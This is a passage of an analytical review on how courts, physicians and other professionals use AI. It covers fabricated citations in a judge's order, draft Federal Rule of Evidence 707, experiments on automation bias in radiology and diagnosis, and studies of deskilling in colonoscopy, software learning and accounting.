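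The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. Wingate removed the order from the public record, replaced it with a corrected version carrying the original date, and refused to restore the first one. The corrected version still cited a case that did not exist. In October 2026 an appeals court cited these errors and Wingate's misreading of Supreme Court decisions when it cancelled the injunction he had later issued and gave the case to another judge. The court did not sanction Wingate.

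The opponent and the higher court both did their jobs, but it took 15 months. The appeals judges called themselves "lucky" that the state's lawyers had attached a copy of the original order to a later motion. Otherwise they would have had to judge the correction without an official public copy of the original. A simple remedy is for courts to keep every withdrawn order on the record and mark it as withdrawn.

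Both judges say they have tightened their reviews. A bill introduced in New York in November 2026 would make it misconduct for judges in that state to knowingly or recklessly use invented legal authority in a ruling. According to Brinsa, the bill covers false descriptions of real cases as well as nonexistent cases, but it would not punish judges merely for using AI or for reading unsettled law in good faith.

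The wider federal judiciary leaves much to individual judges. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, mostly for legal research, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. About a third allowed their staff to use AI, 20.4% prohibited it, and 24.1% had no official policy. Of the respondents, 45.5% said that the court administration had offered them no training.

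If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply used AI, the share of users in the sample would fall to 14%. Use may also have grown since the survey. The figures don't show how often AI has affected a ruling, and a judge who prohibits AI may not know that staff are using it, as Neals discovered.

### Proposed Rule 707

Parties may also offer an AI system's conclusions as evidence. When an expert witness gives an opinion, the other side can question her about her reasoning, but nobody can cross-examine a program. US federal courts admit expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which has four requirements, as Mondaq summarises them:

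1. The testimony helps the judge or jury.
2. It rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. It applies those principles and methods reliably to the facts of the case.

A party could try to avoid these requirements by submitting a program's output without calling an expert. In August 2025 the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a draft Rule 707 to prevent this. As quoted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the draft applies to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would govern the same content from a person. The court may then admit the evidence only if it meets Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempts "the output of simple scientific instruments".

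According to LexBlog (2026), the committee gives the example of a patient who offers an AI diagnostic report to show that her physician missed a disease. Under Rule 707, she would have to show that the system had enough suitable data and that its method is reliable. Good outside tests could establish much of that, as Ortmann would expect. But she would also have to show that the system worked reliably on her own scan. High average accuracy is weak evidence of that if her scan differs from those in the tests, especially if the system is opaque.

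Two practising lawyers, Uslaner and Goldstein (2026), expect in *Proposed AI evidence rule highlights new challenges for federal practitioners* that parties would find the standard difficult and sometimes impossible to meet without an expert. This may be an advantage, since it would push parties to call a witness whom the other side can question, but it would also make such evidence harder for people with little money to afford.

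At a hearing in January 2026, plaintiffs' class-action lawyers and companies' in-house counsel, who usually oppose each other, both objected to the draft rule, Above the Law reports. The American Bar Association calls the rule redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to Lexvisio (2026). Other critics fear that a rule for evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties to leave the expert out. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answers that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She would replace "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", a narrower phrase that matches the concern more closely.

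The Bar Association and Roth disagree partly about how courts behave now. A new rule would add little if judges already apply Rule 702 to a program's conclusions, but it would close a gap if they often admit those conclusions without such a test. A count of recent rulings on such evidence would help decide between the two positions.

In May 2026 the committee declined to move the draft to the next stage. It planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is now more than three years from taking effect, and suggests that the wait may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. For now, judges have to assess AI evidence under rules that don't mention it.

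## Physicians' judgement when AI advice is wrong

When an AI system gives a physician bad advice, the physician is often the only person who might notice. Medicine has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer in court, who gains by finding mistakes in a brief written with AI. It does have the best experiments on whether professionals notice bad advice, because researchers can plant errors in the advice and count how often physicians follow it. A hospital also has to consider how much AI helps when it is right, which is a lot in breast screening.

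### More cancers found with fewer readings

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of their own reading.

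The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not find and physicians diagnosed before the next round or within two years. After following the women up, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported this rate in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
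| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range is from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening is therefore not much worse on this measure, and may be better.

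Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Even at the favourable end of the uncertainty range, the reduction would be about 37. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced before the next screening round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial measured neither deaths nor such overdiagnosis. Somewhat reassuringly, most of the extra cancers were invasive, and AI did not increase the number of low-grade, non-invasive ones.

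The radiologists did not always follow the program. They had instructions to call back every woman in its highest-risk group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they called back only 38.9% of these women. But Hernström and colleagues also hoped that a high score would make a radiologist look harder and that a low one would make her less likely to raise a false alarm. The net effect of this influence in the trial was good, but the results can't show how often a low score led a radiologist to overlook a cancer she would otherwise have seen.

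Trials elsewhere support the same conclusion. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes one in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists without reducing cancer detection. It also describes a Korean study in which a single radiologist found 13.8% more cancers with AI support.

### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong AI advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They told the radiologists that an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

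Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 far exceeds that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The figures also compare good advice with bad advice and don't show how the same radiologists would have done without any, so part of the gap is the help they got from correct suggestions.

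In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The lack of a mark was apparently enough to make readers less likely to find the cancer, even though the AI gave no false suggestion.

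That matters for a scheme like MASAI's, in which a program partly replaces the second reader. Suppose two readers working without AI each miss 29% of such cancers. Together they miss 8% if their errors are independent, and 29% if they miss the same ones. A single reader with the AI misses 61%. The study was small and its designers deliberately included many AI errors, so these figures don't carry over directly to Swedish screening. But a cancer that the program scores as low-risk may well be more likely to be missed than under double reading, even though the program's other contributions more than made up for this in the trial as a whole.

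Experience seems to protect physicians more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's blood vessels. When scans had a false AI finding, inexperienced readers rated them as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that experts are immune. Still, an expert can examine a blood vessel the AI has marked and dismiss the mark, whereas a suggested BI-RADS category doesn't tell her which part of a breast image to check.

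### The same mistake from a colleague

Physicians may follow bad advice because it comes from a machine, or because they tend to follow advice whatever its source. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations in *Do as AI say*. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the participants were told it came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

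Whether the advice was labelled as coming from AI or from a colleague made no significant difference to how accurately physicians diagnosed the cases. Wrong advice misled them about as much under either label. The radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality, yet they were no better at resisting it. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff who say in a survey that they are sceptical of AI will catch its mistakes.

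Gaube and colleagues also suggest that some physicians are consistently susceptible to bad advice and others consistently critical of it, but their experiment is poor evidence that a hospital could solve the problem by choosing the right physicians. Each person received wrong advice in only two cases. Among radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong diagnoses, 28% got both cases wrong, and 44% got one right. This is close to the split of 25%, 25% and 50% that would be expected if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each wrong diagnosis.

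It is better evidence for changing the point at which physicians see the advice. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can show its answer first and lead them to look for evidence that confirms it. In the MASAI trial, radiologists saw the AI's marks only at the end of the reading, much as they would hear a colleague's opinion, but they saw its risk score from the start.

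### Training and a warning light

An obvious remedy is to teach physicians about AI's faults. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

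Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

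The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the other three were unaffected, the loss on the faulty cases was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. If the other participants lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on the faulty cases.

Training clearly did not make these physicians immune. It may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group. Nor did it have a group without AI, so it doesn't show that physicians with faulty advice do worse than those with none. (The puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave did find this, though not with physicians.)

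The same team then tested a warning signal. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half the physicians also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests. The other was a traffic light for each recommendation, which worked as follows, according to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences:

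1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The system averages the three ratings.
3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models are 100% confident.

Qazi and colleagues found that physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). This fits the prediction by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that professionals can still find errors in fluent answers when something prompts them to look. But a red light also indicates that other models gave the answer low confidence, so a physician could reject it without finding the error herself.

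The signal would probably work less well outside the experiment. The researchers had planted the errors, and a model can often detect a mistake that it would not have made. In ordinary use, the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own. ChatGPT is also one of the three raters, and the other two may miss some of the same mistakes. A mistake that all three missed would get a green light, and physicians who had learned to trust the light might then check less than before.

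Nearly all these results come from simulations. One trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier was barely better than chance at telling those physicians' notes from others. This suggests they were not copying wholesale, but it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

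### How often the AI is right

Whether a tool with these effects does more good than harm depends on how often it is right. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *R* the physician's accuracy in those cases, and *W* her accuracy when the AI is wrong. Then

overall accuracy = *a* × *R* + (1 − *a*) × *W*.

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 28 of the 40 test suggestions were right, so *a* was 0.70. For the inexperienced radiologists this gives

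0.70 × 79.7% + 0.30 × 19.8% = 61.7%.

With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same radiologists would reach 76.7%. The table adds the other groups.

| Radiologists | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced | 71.3% | 80.5% |

The formula also shows how good an AI has to be before it is worth using. If a physician's accuracy without AI is *u*, and lies between *W* and *R*, the AI improves her results only if

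*a* > (*u* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*).

If the inexperienced radiologists were right 65% of the time on their own (a made-up figure), an AI would have to be right in more than about 75% of cases to improve their accuracy. The AI in the experiment would make them slightly less accurate.

These calculations assume that physicians rely on a better AI as much as they relied on this one, which is unlikely. A physician who checks every suggestion from an AI that is right 70% of the time encounters an error in about one case in three. At 95% she encounters one in every 20 cases, and at 99% one in every 100. She will probably check less as errors become rarer, and *W* will fall.

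If *W* for the inexperienced radiologists fell from 19.8% to 5%, their overall accuracy with the AI that is right 95% of the time would drop only from 76.7% to 76.0%. If they accepted every suggestion, their accuracy would rise to 95%. So a hospital's average accuracy could improve while its physicians stopped catching the AI's mistakes altogether. The hospital would need to track *W* separately, by following up cases in which the AI later turned out to be wrong or by planting a few known errors.

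A hospital also has to know *a* for its own patients, and the developer's figure may not apply to them. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers did, on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Physicians had seen those alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance of noticing the pattern.

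### Rejecting good advice

With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the inexperienced radiologists in the table would still be wrong in 23.3% of cases. Of those 23.3 percentage points, 4.0 come from cases in which the AI was wrong and 19.3 from cases in which it was right but the radiologist chose another category. Some of the latter may be reasonable disagreements, since neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart. But as an AI improves, a larger share of the remaining errors comes from physicians who reject good advice.

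In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference well within the range of chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4. The researchers had carefully refined its instructions, while 16 of the 25 physicians who had access to it used LLMs less than once a month or had never used one. The scoring also gave points for written reasons for and against each diagnosis, which an LLM supplies in full but a physician short of time may leave out. Goh and colleagues suggest that training physicians to prompt an LLM might narrow the gap. According to Sánchez, they also say physicians may have stuck to their first impressions and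 dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test any of these explanations.

The pattern is broader than this one trial. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. It also reports that people, especially highly trained experts, tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. In a 2026 *Science* study by Peter Brodeur and colleagues, an LLM outperformed physicians on several clinical reasoning tasks. Brodeur told DHInsights, in *AI vs. physicians* (2026), that the team was "in no way" saying AI was ready to replace physicians. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* notes that real decisions also draw on images and bedside examination.

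Physicians do sometimes diagnose more accurately with an LLM. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. They were not allowed to look anything up when working without the assistant, which probably enlarged the difference. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

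In the study, the assistant also ran in consultations where physicians couldn't see its suggestions, so the researchers could count how often physicians made the same mistakes on their own. Physicians made the assistant's mistake 38.8% of the time when the wrong suggestion was hidden and 55.8% of the time when it was visible, a difference that could be due to chance. Automation bias may therefore not explain most of the agreement with wrong advice. But a physician who has never seen the AI's answer is still not a fully independent check on it, because the same cases tend to mislead both.

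Goh's result is compatible with the experiments with planted errors, because physicians who are poor at telling good advice from bad can both accept too much bad advice and reject too much good advice. Urging them to be more sceptical would make them reject more bad advice, but also more good advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried a different arrangement with 70 clinicians, in which the clinician and the AI each assessed a case independently before the AI wrote a synthesis. This records both judgements before either can influence the other, so people can see any disagreement and look into it.

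Sánchez notes that a physician may be legally liable for following a wrong AI recommendation and also for ignoring a right one. Daniel Sokol wrote in the *BMJ* in September 2026 that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. He advises physicians to accept a recommendation only if they have a reason beyond the fact that the system produced it. This is sound advice for a physician who can examine the evidence herself. If she can't, her best reason may be the system's record on similar patients. Ortmann would accept that reason, but Sokol's rule, read strictly, might exclude it.

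### When checking is cheap

Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helped so much in MASAI and so little in Goh's trial because its advice was easier to check in MASAI. In screening, the program marks a place on an image, and a radiologist can look there and decide within moments whether she agrees. In a difficult diagnosis, the LLM gives a conclusion, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it from scratch. If the hypothesis is right, advice improves a physician's work when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task. Similarly, a lawyer can quickly look up whether a case exists but has to read it to see whether it supports her argument.

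Some other evidence fits this hypothesis. AI that flags possible growths during a colonoscopy has also raised detection in randomised trials, and there the physician can inspect the flagged spot. The hypothesis would also explain why the radiologists in Dratsch's study did badly with mammograms while those in MASAI did well, since Dratsch's were given a category for the whole image. It also suggests that false alarms should do less damage than omissions. A radiologist can reject a false mark by looking at it, but to discover that a mark is missing she has to search the whole image, which is the work the AI was supposed to save her.

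If the effort of checking is what matters, an AI that shows its reasoning should help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, 20 cases and GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

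Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helped radiologists spot its errors, but their figures only weakly support this. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it about 30% of the time, similar to those who saw a bare diagnosis (25% to 31%). Among those who saw a ranked list, 63% to 80% followed its first entry. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a bare diagnosis (75%). Among cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, although this comparison excluded the cases in which it could have helped most. More accurate advice may therefore explain much of the gain.

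A physician has to verify each step of a written explanation, so having one doesn't necessarily make an answer quick to check. A fluent wrong argument can take longer to refute than a wrong answer given without one. A mark on an image, by contrast, directs her to evidence she can judge for herself.

Nobody has tested the hypothesis directly, and MASAI and Goh's trial differ in too many other ways to settle it. Researchers could give physicians the same cases and the same mixture of right and wrong diagnoses, and vary only whether the advice points to the finding that would confirm or refute it. If Sánchez is right, *W* should rise in the group directed to the finding, and *R* should not fall. Even when advice is easy to check, physicians would still need to recognise what they are looking at, and one study of colonoscopy suggests that this ability may weaken once they are used to AI help.

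## Professional skill when the AI is taken away

A physician who has to catch an AI system's mistakes needs to be able to judge the case without it. Hila expects this ability to fade with long use of a reliable system.

Besides deskilling experienced people, AI may prevent newcomers from ever acquiring the skill, which *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls "never-skilling". An institution could notice deskilling within months and might reverse it with practice, but never-skilling could stay hidden for decades, until the people who trained without AI retire and nobody is left to teach the skill.

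### A fall in detection in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a physician uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the physician finds at least one. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced a program that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies that physicians did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the program with those they did without AI in the three months after.

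The 19 physicians had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5.

Chance doesn't easily explain a fall of this size, but something other than AI might. The later patients were slightly younger and more often men, but adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. A more serious problem is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier physicians might find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long physicians spent looking, which could have shown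 whether they were hurrying.

The results with AI add to this doubt. Physicians using the program found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. Detection would fall both with and without the program if the clinics had become busier or their patients had changed. The same would happen if physicians had become less attentive on all days and the program made up for only part of the loss.

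Three months is also a short time to forget a skill built over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that physicians who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. That would be a lapse of attention, which should be easier to reverse than a loss of ability. The physicians also found about as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, so the adenomas they missed were probably less dangerous. Sánchez's review classifies the study as a "signal", meaning a result that suggests a hypothesis but doesn't establish it.

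### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the procedures in which the physician found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Physicians | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
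|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after giving up AI than before using it. But for the experienced physicians, a fall of roughly five percentage points is within the uncertainty range, and that would be nearly as large as the fall among the Polish physicians. The inexperienced physicians had also gained well over a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some harm from AI. And if the Polish physicians mostly missed small adenomas, a count that excludes anything under 5 mm might not detect the same problem.

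Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish physicians were still switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. However, physicians in a Japanese hospital also kept switching, because only half of its examination rooms had AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies performed there over three years and found no decline in adenoma detection in the procedures without AI. Physicians who had been good at finding adenomas even improved.

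An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed this result but noted that it came from one hospital and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that the physicians in the Japanese study found more than twice as many invasive cancers per procedure without AI as with it. It suggests that the program distracts physicians with trivial growths. But physicians seldom overlook an invasive cancer, so the gap may instead come from differences between the two groups of patients that remained after matching.

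None of the three studies settles the matter, because none randomly assigned physicians to work with or without AI for months and then tested them unaided. For now, the Polish fall looks more like a temporary lapse, or an effect of changed conditions, than a lasting loss of skill.

### Skills that never form

The evidence on learning is stronger because it includes a randomised trial. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of tools for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone had 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they understood Trio's concepts and could read code that used it and find errors in it.

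Engineers who used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who worked without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the engineers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it.

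Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
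| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. This doesn't prove that asking for explanations preserves learning, because people chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious or more able may have asked better questions.

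The trial also measured learning from a single short session, with a quiz straight afterwards. The engineers received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to study Trio for its own sake. Someone who needed Trio every week at work might catch up. On the other hand, the assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind current systems, and people had to ask for each piece of help. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with AI agents, which can do the work without anyone having to think of a question.

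Other experiments have had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that AI repeatedly improves people's immediate performance while leaving their later unaided performance unchanged or lower, though the outcome depends heavily on how they use it. The paper warns that the usual measures of AI adoption could miss a decline in how many people are acquiring new skills, because they track how people use the skills they already have. It doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

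### Accountants who had forgotten

A company can also overlook the loss of an old skill. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm in northern Europe that had used a program to manage clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The program calculated how much value the assets lost each year and prepared figures for the tax forms. After seven years, the firm dropped it to simplify its computer systems. Experienced accountants then found that they no longer knew how to do the work by hand. (A news article by Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*, says they had used the program for more than a decade.)

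Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle. As the accountants relied more on the program, they checked its results less carefully. One recalled checking the output "at an approximate level only". Checking less weakened their understanding of the task, which made them need the program more. As long as the program worked, they had no need to notice that they understood less.

The accountants slowly relearned the task by doing it, so the loss was not permanent. The evidence comes from interviews with 16 people, most of them at this one firm, and nobody had tested the accountants' skill before they started using the program. It therefore can't show how common such losses are. But it shows that a firm can lose a skill without knowing it, even when it uses a conventional program rather than an LLM.

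### Why some skills should lapse

Losing a skill is not always bad, because people who keep practising one they no longer need have less time to learn something useful. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Some people also gain abilities by using AI. Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, and 36.9% described doing work with AI that had previously been beyond their reach.

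The same argument applies to colonoscopy. Suppose the Polish fall was real deskilling, and AI adds 8.1 percentage points to detection, the average gain in 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. Let *b* be the detection rate before AI, *u* the later rate without AI, *v* the later rate with it, and *s* the share of procedures that use it. Patients as a whole are better off if

*s* > (*b* − *u*) / (*v* − *u*).

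With *b* at 28.4%, *u* at 22.4% and *v* at 30.5%, a hospital's overall detection rate is higher than before it adopted AI if it uses AI in more than about 74% of procedures. In a survey of 124 endoscopists who treat American veterans, about three-quarters reported exceeding that level, using AI in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. But if *v* is only 25.3%, as it was in the Polish centres, no amount of AI use makes up for the loss.

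This argument is strong when a tool is reliable, always available, and fails in ways that people notice. A surgeon usually notices when an operation goes badly, and the accountants noticed when their program was gone. But when a program fails to mark an adenoma and the physician overlooks it too, the patient goes home with a normal result. If a cancer appears years later, the hospital may never connect it with the program.

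Someone must be able to notice when an AI tool fails, but not every physician who uses it needs that ability. Outside researchers noticed the failures of the Epic Sepsis Model. A hospital could let most of its staff rely on a tool if enough people elsewhere could still establish the right answer without it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that obsolete skills should lapse, but see a problem when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand. A physician who signs off on each examination needs more skill than one who passes on the result of a well-audited machine.

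People who stop doing a task may also struggle to stay able to check it. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz, partly because they expect its finer details to matter less as AI improves. They instead tested the skills people need to supervise AI, and those suffered. If engineers learn to find errors mainly by making and fixing their own, a profession that stops writing code will need another way to train people to check it.

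### Practice without the machine

Pilots who occasionally fly by hand stay in practice for when the automatic systems fail. According to research cited by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, pilots' loss of skill was a key reason for some crashes. Hospitals could similarly require physicians to handle some cases without AI.

There is little evidence that regular work without AI would prevent deskilling. The Polish physicians did 47% of their later procedures without AI, and their detection rate still fell. Either frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent deskilling, or the fall had another cause and the study can't show whether unaided work helps. The Japanese physicians also worked regularly without AI and did not get worse, but their study had no comparison group that used AI all the time. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no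 established solution against deskilling right now".

One reason may be that unaided cases provide only part of what people need to keep a skill. *Ontological deskilling* describes the view that skills weaken when people lose chances for repetition, correction and consolidation. A day without AI provides repetition, but a physician who overlooks an adenoma that day will probably never find out. A hospital could record the examination, run the AI program on the video afterwards and show her what she missed. She could also practise on recorded cases, without any patient getting a less thorough examination. This seems promising but would need a trial.

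Hospitals also have to decide when to introduce AI to trainees. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes an editorial warning that AI may become a crutch that hides a trainee's weaknesses until it is removed. The Norwegian results are mildly reassuring, since the inexperienced physicians did no worse after using AI than before. But all of them had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so the study provides little evidence about people who learn with AI from the start.

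AI can also be designed to teach. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, people practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot, outside a living body, while AI showed some of them the path an expert's instruments would take. Those people also did better than the control group in three test sessions without the guidance. Anthropic suggests using the learning modes that companies now offer in Claude and ChatGPT, which aim to build understanding as well as give answers. The trial of software engineers gives some reason to expect these modes to help, but it didn't test them.

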